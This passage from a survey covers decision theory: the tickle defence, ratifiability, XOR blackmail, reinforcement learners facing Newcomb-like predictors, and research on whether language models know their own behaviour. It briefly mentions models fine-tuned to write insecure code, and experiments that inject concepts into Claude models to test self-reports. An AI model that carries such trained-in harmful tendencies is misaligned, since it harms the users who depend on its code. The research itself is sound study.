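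Treutlein traces the problem in both examples to an inconsistency. The robots assign some probability to being the other type, but they score the outcomes with the utility function they actually have. A consistent robot would score the possibility of being the other type with the other type's utilities. In Demski's version, smoking would then be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 to every robot and abstaining −50, so all of them would smoke. The choice would then be no evidence of a robot's type, and EDT and CDT would recommend the same choice. Some robots would smoke without liking it, because they can't tell what they like.

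Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword that leads good people to do heroic things and gives evil people a lifelong itch. People don't know which kind they are, so if most are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. A person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of using it and infer that they are good, but the commenter counts this as extra information that the robots lack. The feeling is a tickle, and it would make EDT and CDT agree again. Without it, the intuition for caution seems weaker than it first looks, because if everyone followed EDT, only good people would take the sword, and none would regret it.

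Demski first answered the objection by proposing to score each act by how much better it does than the alternative, given what the act reveals. Treutlein replied that this resembles Wedgwood's theory and still fails in his example, where abstaining scores 40 for a smoke-lover that remains 50% sure of its type, while smoking scores only 10. Demski then suggested that an agent should first condition on the act it will choose, and check that no other act would have better effects. He soon recognised this as the ratifiability condition. It lets Treutlein's smoke-lover smoke, since a robot that knows it will smoke knows that it is a smoke-lover. But it also lets the robot abstain, because knowing that it will abstain leaves it unsure of its type, and smoking is then too risky.

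### Knowing one's own strategy

Ratifiability also gave Demski a stronger result about when the rules agree. In October 2017 he argued that an agent needs to know only its mixed strategy, meaning the probability with which it will perform each act. It doesn't need to know its desires or how it arrived at the strategy. The argument rests on five assumptions:

- The evidential agent and the causal agent work from the same graph and the same probabilities.
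- An agent gives an act more than some tiny probability ε only if no other act has a higher expected value by that agent's rule.
- Every act keeps a probability of at least ε, so that the agent can always condition on it.
- The agent already knows its mixed strategy when it calculates these values. This is the ratifiability requirement, applied to strategies.
- The mixed strategy is the only direct cause of the act. Anything else that is correlated with the random pick must be an effect of it.

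By the last assumption, the strategy D is the whole of X in the earlier proof, and by the fourth, the agent observes D. So P(s | a, D) equals P(s | do(a), D), and each act has the same value under both rules. Given the second and third assumptions, both rules therefore allow exactly the same strategies.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that ε is one in a thousand and that the predictor reads strategies but can't foresee the random pick. A player who knows she is 99.9% likely to take one box thinks the million is probably there, and would still think so if chance made her take both. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, so her strategy violates the second assumption. The only strategy that satisfies all five is to take both boxes 99.9% of the time. In Death in Damascus, if Death foresees the odds but not the result, both agents flee with probability 0.449.

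An evidential agent with a chance device preferred a setting of 0.474 in that problem because it compared the settings. Demski's agents compare only the acts, and he acknowledges that comparing strategies would invalidate his result. He excludes that comparison because an agent that already knows its strategy gives every other strategy a probability of zero, and so can't condition on any of them. His position is consistent, but an evidentialist who sees no reason to adopt the ratifiability requirement can reject it.

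The fifth assumption excludes predictors that foresee the random pick as well as the strategy. If Death knows how every coin will land, an evidential agent stays in Damascus while a causal agent keeps randomising. If Newcomb's predictor is perfect, the evidential agent takes one box. Demski proposed a "law of logical causality" for such cases. Under this law, if conditioning on an event changes the probability an agent gives to its own act, the agent should treat the event as an effect of that act. A perfect prediction would then count as an effect of the choice, so a causal agent would take one box too. Demski called the law rough and suspected it would cause trouble in a puzzle where an agent's act is evidence about whether its own logic is consistent.

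The assumption also fails if something besides the strategy can produce the act. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes $1. Taking $100 would then almost certainly mean that a ray had struck her, so its evidential value is about 100 − 1,000 = −900. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief about herself is true. Her self-knowledge keeps her choosing badly. If she had believed that she almost always takes $100, she would have taken it, and that belief would also have been true. A causal agent takes the $100 whichever of these beliefs she holds.

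Demski also extended his argument to agents that know their strategy almost exactly, meaning that their estimate of each act's probability is off by at most a small proportion δ. The act can then change the probability of any state by at most about 4δ. In Newcomb's problem the rules agree if this change is below 0.001, so it is enough for the player to know the probability of each act to within 0.025% of its value. This applies to the unlikely act too. If she takes one box one time in a thousand, knowing that the probability is "about one in a thousand" doesn't guarantee that the rules agree. Leo had to meet a similarly demanding standard when he read his craving.

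Demski was nevertheless optimistic. Mathematicians had by then built formal systems that can reason accurately about their own beliefs, and he took this as a sign that advanced AI systems would face no fundamental barrier to introspection. He called his proofs versions of the tickle defence and thought philosophers already understood the point better than AI researchers did. He later added a note saying that a discussion had made him much less optimistic, because his framework couldn't represent a problem called XOR blackmail.

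### A letter that creates the correlation

XOR blackmail is a simpler form of the problem that Fallenstein had described in 2014, after working on it with Nate Soares. XOR is the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The letter explains the whole procedure and asks for the money. The predictor sends it only in two of the four possible cases:

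| | Predictor expects her to pay | Predictor expects her to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Sends the letter | Sends nothing |
| Termites | Sends nothing | Sends the letter |

The letter arrives. If the predictor never errs, then paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she has them:

V(pay) = −1,000

V(refuse) = −1,000,000

An evidential agent pays. A causal agent refuses, because her payment can't remove termites and costs $1,000 whether or not they are there.

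Paying looks worse when we compare people who would pay with people who would refuse. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. People who would refuse lose $10,000 on average, all of it from termites. People who would pay have termites just as often and also pay the predictor in the other 99 cases, so they lose 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990. In return, they get letters that always turn out to be good news. They therefore can't defend their choice as one-boxers do, by pointing out that people who choose as they do end up richer.

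The termites and the woman's character are unconnected before the letter arrives. The letter connects them because it is a common effect of both, and two independent causes become correlated for anyone who knows that their common effect has occurred. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank may be unrelated, but if a car won't start and the tank turns out to be full, a flat battery becomes much more likely. Likewise, the woman's action is evidence about what the predictor expected of her, and once she has the letter, any such evidence is also evidence about termites.

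Leo's craving could screen off his smoking from the lesion because it lay causally between them. The woman has no corresponding feeling. She may know exactly how much she dislikes termites and losing money, but termites don't influence her desires, so she can't infer anything about the house from them. The probability of termites given the letter remains 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the tickle defence doesn't help her at all, even if she knows herself perfectly.

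The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 99% of the time, whether she pays or refuses, and 1% of houses have termites, the probability of termites given the letter is 50% if she refuses and about 0.01% if she pays. The difference is about 0.5, roughly 500 times the threshold, which is again 0.001. It stays above the threshold as long as the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

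Knowing what the predictor expected would change her choice. If she knew that it expected her to pay, she could infer from the letter that the house was free of termites, and she could refuse and keep her $1,000. If she knew that it expected her to refuse, she would have termites in any case, and paying would be a waste. In the graph, the direct cause she fails to observe is her own disposition to pay or refuse, which the predictor has read. So XOR blackmail doesn't refute Demski's condition about unobserved causes, but it does show that an agent who knows her own desires may know the wrong cause.

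If the predictor is infallible, an evidential agent who can work out her own disposition falls under the exception in the proof. If she is certain that she is disposed to pay, refusing has a probability of zero and no evidential value. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop an evidential agent from paying is to make her certain that she won't. They quote with approval Joyce's point that a theory can't be considered correct if it works only for agents already persuaded to choose well.

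They also say that ratification can't stop her from paying, which is true only if the predictor foresees her final act. By Harper's definition, paying is not ratifiable, because if we suppose she pays, the house has no termites and refusing would save her $1,000. Refusing is ratifiable, because if we suppose she refuses, the house has termites and paying would only add to the cost. Jeffrey's test gives the same result if the predictor foresees her decision but not any slip in carrying it out. If it also foresees slips, Jeffrey's test gives the opposite result, because a woman who decides to pay but somehow fails to do so probably has termites. If one house in a hundred is infested, the predictor needs to foresee only about 9% of such slips to reverse the result.

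Demski's framework seems to have the same problem. If the predictor foresees only the strategy, his result applies and an evidential agent refuses. If it foresees the final act, his fifth assumption makes the letter an effect of that act. But the agent reads the letter before acting, so the letter is also a cause of the act, and a causal graph can't contain a loop.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to support their theory, functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. Their agent refuses to pay because no output of the procedure affects the termites, but it takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the procedure's output.

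### An agent that can't predict itself

In Fallenstein's original version, the agent is a program that trades on the stock market. It assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends an e-mail demanding $100 million on the same terms as the letter. An evidential program pays, since losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million. A program that refuses such demands loses $0.6 million on average, while one that pays loses $100.2 million.

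Demski tried to apply the tickle defence in a comment below the post. The program can recognise that the argument for paying works on programs like itself, and so can predict that the researcher expected it to pay. Its act then gives it no further evidence about the scandal. When it considers refusing, it still thinks the researcher expected payment, so it refuses. But then the argument for paying didn't work, which contradicts the starting assumption.

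He found this implausible, because a program that supposes it refuses will probably also suppose that the researcher foresaw the refusal. He then described a more precise agent for which the defence definitely fails. This agent searches for a proof of what it will do. If it finds one, it does something else, a policy researchers call the chicken rule. Otherwise it performs the act with the highest evidential value. The rule is meant to keep every act possible from the agent's own point of view. A proof that the agent will pay would make it refuse, so if its reasoning is sound, no such proof exists.

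The rule protects the conditional probabilities that EDT needs, but it also removes the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires. The program can't deduce that it will pay, because it can't rule out that the rule will apply. But it knows that the researcher predicts correctly, so it still treats its act as evidence about the scandal, and pays.

The tickle defence requires an agent to know its disposition well and still give some probability to acting against it, so it fails if the agent knows too little about its disposition or is certain what it will do. Acting against the disposition must also not be evidence that the predictor foresaw that act.

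Demski added that an evidential program that learned of the scheme beforehand would avoid paying by sending the researcher's e-mails straight to the spam folder, because before an e-mail arrives, its disposition to pay is only an expense. Fallenstein agreed, and compared the program to a causal agent that gladly drinks a potion before the predictor examines it, so that it can't lift more than one box.

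### Past acts as a tickle

All of these agents make a single choice. An agent that acts repeatedly also has a record of what it has done, and might learn about its hidden state from that. Everitt and colleagues extended both rules to such agents. At each step the agent acts and then observes something, and it plans for a fixed number of steps. Let h be the history of its acts and observations so far, a its next act and s the hidden state. They find two natural evidential rules and one causal rule, which differ in the probabilities they use for the hidden state:

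| Rule | Probability of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(s given h and a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(s given h and everything the agent plans to do from now on) |
| Causal | P(s given h) |

All three rules condition on the history, which includes the agent's own past acts. A causal agent therefore treats its past behaviour as evidence about itself, but not the act it is now choosing. Past acts can in principle play the same role as a tickle. If the history has already revealed the hidden state, the next act gives no further evidence about it, so the action-evidential and causal rules give the same answer.

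The researchers replace the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people both fond of cats and ill. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless, but a sign of the parasite. To see how a record might help, suppose the agent meets a kitten every day. Half of all agents have the parasite. Those with it pet each kitten with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.1. No symptoms appear until later.

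| Kittens petted so far, with none refused | Chance of parasite if it pets this one | Chance of parasite if it refuses | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 1 | 98.8% | 50% | 48.8 |
| 2 | 99.86% | 90% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 99.98% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 99.998% | 99.86% | 0.14 |

With Leo's stakes, 1 for the pleasure and 100 for the illness, the threshold is one percentage point. An evidential agent that has petted four kittens and considers only the one in front of it will pet the fifth. It has already learned from its past choices what kind of agent it is, so one more pat adds almost no evidence.

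But an agent that had followed EDT from the start would have refused the first kitten, when the gap was 80 points. By the same arithmetic, four refusals would make it so confident of its health that it would pet the fifth kitten. That would weaken its confidence enough for it to refuse the sixth, and it would then alternate between petting and refusing. This is absurd, because an infected agent would make the same calculation and refuse too. The refusals are therefore no evidence about the parasite, and the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 don't apply to an agent that chooses this way. Price made a similar objection about Coco and his chocolate. Past acts can serve as a tickle if the agent performed them for ordinary reasons, before it began to worry about what they would reveal, or if the hidden state also affects how the agent calculates.

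A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* described an agent considering a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The agent estimates a 50% chance of success. Running a computation first would subtract 10 from the total value but revise that estimate to either 1% or 99%. The expected value is 34.5 if the agent runs the computation first and −450 if it attempts the mission without it. The commenter argued that an evidential agent might skip the computation, reasoning that if it finds itself attempting the mission, it must have computed that success was 99% likely. Demski replied that the agent conditions on everything it knows, including the fact that it hasn't run the computation. The commenter conceded that the example rested on a mistake, but said it still indicated how badly designed an agent must be before the evidential and causal rules recommend different actions.

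Future acts are more troublesome than past ones. In a longer version of the kitten problem, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may meet a kitten afterwards. The causal agent and the action-evidential agent both see the doctor. The policy-evidential agent reasons that it would leave a kitten alone if it met one, takes this as evidence that it is probably healthy, and saves the fee, even though it may never meet a kitten. Even with only one possible hidden state, this agent can disagree with the other two, because it also treats its future acts as evidence about what it will observe next.

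## Reinforcement learning when the environment predicts the learner

Many reinforcement-learning systems have no beliefs like those the agents in the previous section had about hunters, letters and parasites. Such a learner tries acts, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the acts that have brought high rewards. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and the act. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when it also depends on the learner's policy, which is the probability that the learner takes each act in each situation.

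Their example is a self-driving car that must choose between careful and aggressive driving. Suppose it picks one at random each morning, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days will have fewer accidents and slightly longer trips, so careful driving looks better. But if the car always drives carefully and other drivers know it, they will cut in front of it. Trips then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully when other drivers don't know it, which differs from the effect of being known to drive carefully.

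### An average that looks evidential

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the average reward that follows each act. After each round, the learner moves its estimate for the chosen act part of the way towards the reward it received. It mostly takes the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores. An epsilon-greedy learner explores with a small fixed or shrinking probability. A softmax learner gives every act some probability but favours those with higher estimates, concentrating on the best as a setting called the temperature falls.

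The average reward that follows an act resembles evidential expected utility because it reflects everything correlated with the act, whether or not the act caused it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argued that a procedure of this general kind leads to EDT. So one might expect a value-based learner to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

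Suppose the predictor knows the learner's policy but can't foresee the random pick. If the learner takes one box with probability x, the million is in the opaque box with probability x. Now suppose the learner plays 1,000 rounds with x at 90%, and another 1,000 with x at 10%:

| | Average reward after one box | Average reward after both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rounds, x = 90% | $900,000 (900 rounds) | $901,000 (100 rounds) |
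| Next 1,000 rounds, x = 10% | $100,000 (100 rounds) | $101,000 (900 rounds) |
| All 2,000 rounds | $820,000 | $181,000 |

Over all the rounds, taking one box earns $639,000 more on average than taking both, but within each set of 1,000 rounds, taking both earns $1,000 more. The policy is a common cause of the act and the contents of the box, so the two are correlated only while the policy is changing. Once it stops changing, the learner's newer data come from a single row of the table, and the advantage of taking one box disappears.

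### Why a settled learner has a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues generalize this in their main theorem. They assume that in the long run the learner almost always takes an act whose estimated reward is at or very near the highest, and that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true average rewards under the limiting policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner still takes under it is among the best given that policy.

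Suppose the policy converges, and some act a is worse than the best act by an amount d under the final policy. By the second assumption, the estimate for a eventually stays at least d/2 below the highest estimate. By the first, the learner's probability of taking a then shrinks to zero, so the final policy doesn't include a.

Common learning rules satisfy the second assumption if the learner tries every act infinitely often, adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate, and faces an environment that responds continuously to its policy. A predictor that estimates the policy by sampling the learner's behaviour responds continuously. Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in such environments, using the fixed-point theorem that Halpern used for ratifiable acts.

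They treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act. Jeffrey had to imagine strokes and truth serum to separate the two, but a learner that picks at random separates them by design. The reward for an act is defined even if the policy never takes it, so nobody has to work out what a slip would be evidence of.

### Newcomb's problem, learned by trial

In Newcomb's problem with this predictor, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, since it earns $1,000 more than taking one at every value of x. A policy's average payoff is 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x), which is highest when the learner always takes one box.

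A softmax learner gets to two-boxing gradually. If its temperature falls slowly enough for its estimates to keep up with its policy, the estimate for both boxes stays $1,000 ahead, and that lead matters more as the temperature drops:

| Temperature (in dollars) | Probability of taking one box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47.5% | $475,500 |
| 1,000 | 26.9% | $269,700 |
| 200 | 0.7% | $7,700 |
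| Approaching 0 | Approaching 0% | Approaching $1,000 |

Each small shift looks like an improvement to the learner, but it ends up earning about a five-hundredth of what it earned when choosing almost at random.

The learner ends up choosing like a causal agent, but without anything Eells would recognise as self-knowledge. It has no concept of a cause and can't observe its own inclinations. Demski's result on mixed strategies needed an agent that knows its own strategy, but the learner only needs its policy to be settled before each act and to stay nearly the same for long enough. Its averages then compare acts that come from the same policy, so they have the same effect as Leo's knowledge of his craving.

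However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner ends up two-boxing. Take an epsilon-greedy learner that explores 1% of the time and starts out strongly favouring one box. The million is then there in 99% of rounds, so one box averages $990,000 and both boxes average $991,000. Its occasional trials of both boxes eventually raise its estimate for both above its estimate for one, and it switches. The predictor now expects it to take both, so its average reward drops to about $11,000. The estimate for both boxes falls, and the learner switches back. The two estimates stay level if about one in a thousand of its two-box rounds comes from a period when it favours both boxes. So it takes one box about 99% of the time and never settles. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only policies that converge, and with what Bell and colleagues prove about long-run frequencies.

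If a learner eventually stops exploring, it can settle on one box. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy then only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition. A learner that no longer tries taking both boxes won't find out that doing so pays an extra thousand, and it keeps collecting the million.

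Sometimes the best policy fails even this weaker test. In another of their examples, a policy that takes act 1 with probability p earns 1 − 100(p − ½)² when it takes act 1, and 1 less when it takes act 2. The best policy takes act 1 in 50.5% of rounds and averages about 0.5. But act 1 earns 1 more than act 2 whatever the policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to take act 1 every time, which earns −24.

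### Learners that never settle

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is a mixture of the two cities. Bell and colleagues use a version in which the cities are equally attractive, so the mixture is half and half. An epsilon-greedy learner whose exploration fades can't converge to this mixture, because it always strongly favours one city, though it keeps switching which one. Death knows the learner's current policy and goes to each city with the probability that the policy gives it. With 1% exploration, the learner survives about 2% of the time, even if it spends half its days in each city. A learner that mixed evenly would survive half the time.

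Softmax learners can do better. In an asymmetric version, a man who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5 instead of 0, and the only ratifiable policy, also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In simulations, softmax learners reliably found this policy if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act game, the Repellor Problem, in which softmax learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it. They proved that such learners almost surely never converge to it.

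A more natural example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the learner's probabilities. A win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. A learner that always played rock would always draw. But a learner that mostly plays rock discovers that paper wins, so it moves to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is the even mixture, which averages −3. In the simulations, learners cycled through the three acts, and the epsilon-greedy learners' cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither type converges, but have not proved it.

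### Foreseeing the policy or foreseeing the act

If the predictor instead foresees the sampled act itself, with a fixed accuracy, the learner faces an ordinary problem with fixed rewards. Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that most versions of Newcomb's problem describe such a predictor, along with a player who can't randomise unpredictably. If the predictor is right 9 times in 10, one box averages $900,000 and both boxes $101,000, however the learner's policy changes, so the learner takes one box. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the expected-utility solution to Newcomb's problem. In Nozick's terms that solution is to take one box, as one would expect if their predictor foresaw acts.

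In an intermediate case, suppose the predictor foresees the act in a fraction q of rounds and knows only the policy in the rest. Under any fixed policy, taking one box then earns 1,000,000q − 1,000 more on average than taking both. The learner's estimates favour one box if q is above 0.001, the same threshold that applies to an evidential agent's residual correlation. Holding the policy fixed removes the correlation that comes from the policy, but not any that comes from the random pick.

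Bell and colleagues think a predictor that reads policies is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code can work out its probabilities even if the program picks its acts pseudo-randomly. That seems right if the seed for its random numbers is secret. Anyone who has the seed can predict each act exactly, so the same learner could take one box or two depending on whether the seed leaked.

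### Training the policy directly

The 2021 theorem covers only learners that estimate the value of acts. Bell and colleagues left open what happens with policy-gradient training, which directly adjusts the probabilities of acts in whatever direction seems to increase reward.

In Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability x has an average payoff of 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x). The slope is +999,000, so the learner should raise x. The standard policy-gradient formula instead gives a slope of −1,000, because it compares the rewards that follow each act under the current policy. It assumes that the environment doesn't react to the policy, so it leaves out the 1,000,000 from x's effect on the contents of the box. A learner trained this way should therefore drift towards taking both boxes too.

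Much of the later work on this is called performative reinforcement learning, which covers cases where deploying a policy changes its environment. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy performatively stable if it is the best one in the environment it produces, which is essentially ratifiability. A performatively optimal policy gets the most reward once the environment has reacted. They show that repeatedly retraining a policy in its changed environment, fully or by small gradient steps, converges to a stable policy if the environment reacts mildly enough and the training objective includes a suitable penalty. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, extend this approach to a class of games with several learners, where ordinary policy-gradient methods reach an approximately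 stable equilibrium.

Since 2025, some researchers have aimed at the optimal policy instead. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing gradient terms, which account for how rewards and transitions between situations change with the policy. Its guarantee allows a shortfall of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. This is loose, because a learner would collect the same total from one unit of reward at every step forever. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) estimates the whole gradient by trying slightly different policies and comparing their total returns. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box 50% of the time averages $500,500 and doing so 51% of the time averages $510,490, so the comparison favours taking one box. The proof that this method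 finds the optimum requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy and that the bonus for randomness be large compared with that response.

A recent result strengthens the case that ordinary learning leads to two-boxing. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies a learner that gradually raises the probability of acts with higher values, and evaluates the whole series of policies it has used. Over time, this series reaches local stability, however abruptly the environment reacts. Global stability, which compares the series with every alternative policy, can fail when the policy also affects which situations the learner meets. Newcomb's problem has only one situation, so local and global stability are the same. There, a series falls short of stability by $1,000 times its average probability of one-boxing. That average must therefore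 shrink towards zero, so this learner can't hover around one-boxing as the epsilon-greedy learner did.

### Scoring whole policies, and who gives the score

An agent can also arrive at one-boxing by assigning values to policies instead of acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent rates each policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses. With $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one, their agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy in reading its policy is above 55%, which is the best policy. But the experiment provides little evidence about learning, because the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The worst-case rule also doesn't appear to affect the choice, since any agent that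 compared whole policies with the same information would choose the same way. An evidential agent with a chance device made the same kind of comparison in Death in Damascus, and the setting it preferred, like one-boxing, wasn't ratifiable.

All of these learners receive the money that is actually in the boxes, but a learner may instead receive a score from an overseer who hasn't seen inside. Oesterheld (2019) analysed this case and found that the learner's choices then depend on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate expected utility. An overseer who follows EDT and trusts the predictor would score taking one box far higher than taking both, while one who follows CDT would always score taking both 1,000 higher. A value-based learner trained on these scores would take one box under the first overseer and both under the second, even with the same predictor and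 learning rule.

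## Language models since 2024: self-knowledge and Newcomb-like choices

A large language model is a program that continues text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Unlike a learner that only keeps averages of its rewards, it can answer questions about itself, and its training text includes a good deal of argument about Newcomb's problem. Since 2024, researchers have given models Newcomb's problem, asked them what drives their choices, and compared their answers with what they do, but mostly in separate experiments.

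Self-knowledge can mean knowing which act one will perform, as Jeffrey's 1981 agent does, or knowing the beliefs and desires behind the act, as Eells's agent does. A language model could have the first kind without the second.

### Models that predict their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own responses to prompts. They asked, for example, what the second character of a response would be, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction.

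At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first, to test whether the first was doing more than learning its own habits from the examples. If it was learning only from the examples, the second model should predict those habits just as well.

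| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, and its accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% however many examples it saw. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

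This is evidence that models know something about themselves, but mainly about their own acts. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer and then reads off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model that simulates its choice in advance learns which box it will take, as Jeffrey's player does, but it may still not know why.

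In one test, which came closer to the causes of an answer, they asked models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. So Llama showed no special knowledge of what influences it.

### Models that report what moves them

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks or writing insecure code, without describing the tendency. The models could then describe it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that the models may have had access to their new tendency, or the training may also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

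Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report more detailed causes of their choices. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. They gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to +100 and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character. The training data did not include the weights.

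They then estimated the weights each model actually used from 50 new choices per character, and in separate conversations asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The model couldn't guess the weights from common sense because they were random, and it couldn't infer them from its choices because it never saw those choices while reporting.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
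|---|---|---|
| Model without the preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also helped with choices for new characters, where the models relied on preferences that nobody had trained into them. GPT-4o's correlation for these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

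This is closer to Eells's metatickle than anything in Binder's experiments is, since the weights cause the choice. But a correlation of 0.74 means the reports account for only a little over half of the variation in the weights. The weights also belong to a character the model was imitating, so it isn't clear that they count as the model's own desires.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might have taught the models to give accurate reports as a side effect. This may not matter much for the tickle defence, because Leo, the smoker, could have learned of his craving from a brain scan and still smoked. But he had to use what he learned when he decided. The experiment kept reports and choices in separate conversations, so it doesn't show whether a model uses knowledge of its weights when it chooses.

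### Would a near-twin know as much?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, set a stricter test of privileged access. Binder's outsiders were quite different from the models they predicted, so a model might have predicted itself better only because no outsider was as similar to it. Song and colleagues therefore used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

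The researchers used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared which sentence a model was more likely to produce, based on its own probabilities, with its reply to a direct question, such as which sentence is better English. Most models did well by both measures, but the two agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's replies should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's. Song and colleagues found no such effect, either here or in a second experiment on word prediction. How well one model's replies predicted another's probabilities depended on how similar the models were, and a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own.

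The two sets of results are compatible, because Binder's models also did poorly until the researchers trained them to predict themselves, and Song and colleagues used no such training. Song and colleagues also studied the probability of a sentence, which is quite different from the reasons for a choice.

The near-twin test matters for the tickle defence because a model that knows about itself only what any similar model could guess doesn't know the quirks that distinguish it from the others. Its act may still reveal those quirks, and a predictor who had examined this particular model could have relied on them.

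### Noticing an internal state

The most direct evidence of access comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic. Lindsey changed a model's internal activity as it ran and checked whether its reports changed too. For example, he recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a control text, and added the difference back in while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

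In the prompt printed in the follow-up paper *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the experimenter tells the model that half the trials contain an injected thought. A model that always answered yes would be wrong on the other half, the control trials.

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. The best two, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at the right depth and strength. Opus 4.1 sometimes did so before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

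Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate, depends causally on the state by a route that doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output, and describes a state the model had already registered. He concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the last condition. They do show that some reports depend on internal states, which a good prediction alone would not show. However, the states were concepts he had planted, and a model that can detect the idea of shouting may not be able to detect a motive.

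Another of his experiments bears on slips between deciding and doing. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's output as if the model had written it. When asked, the model answered that the word was an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. The model seems to have used its earlier internal state to judge whether the act was its own. Jeffrey needed roughly this distinction between a decision and a mishap, but here an experimenter could make the model mistake one for the other.

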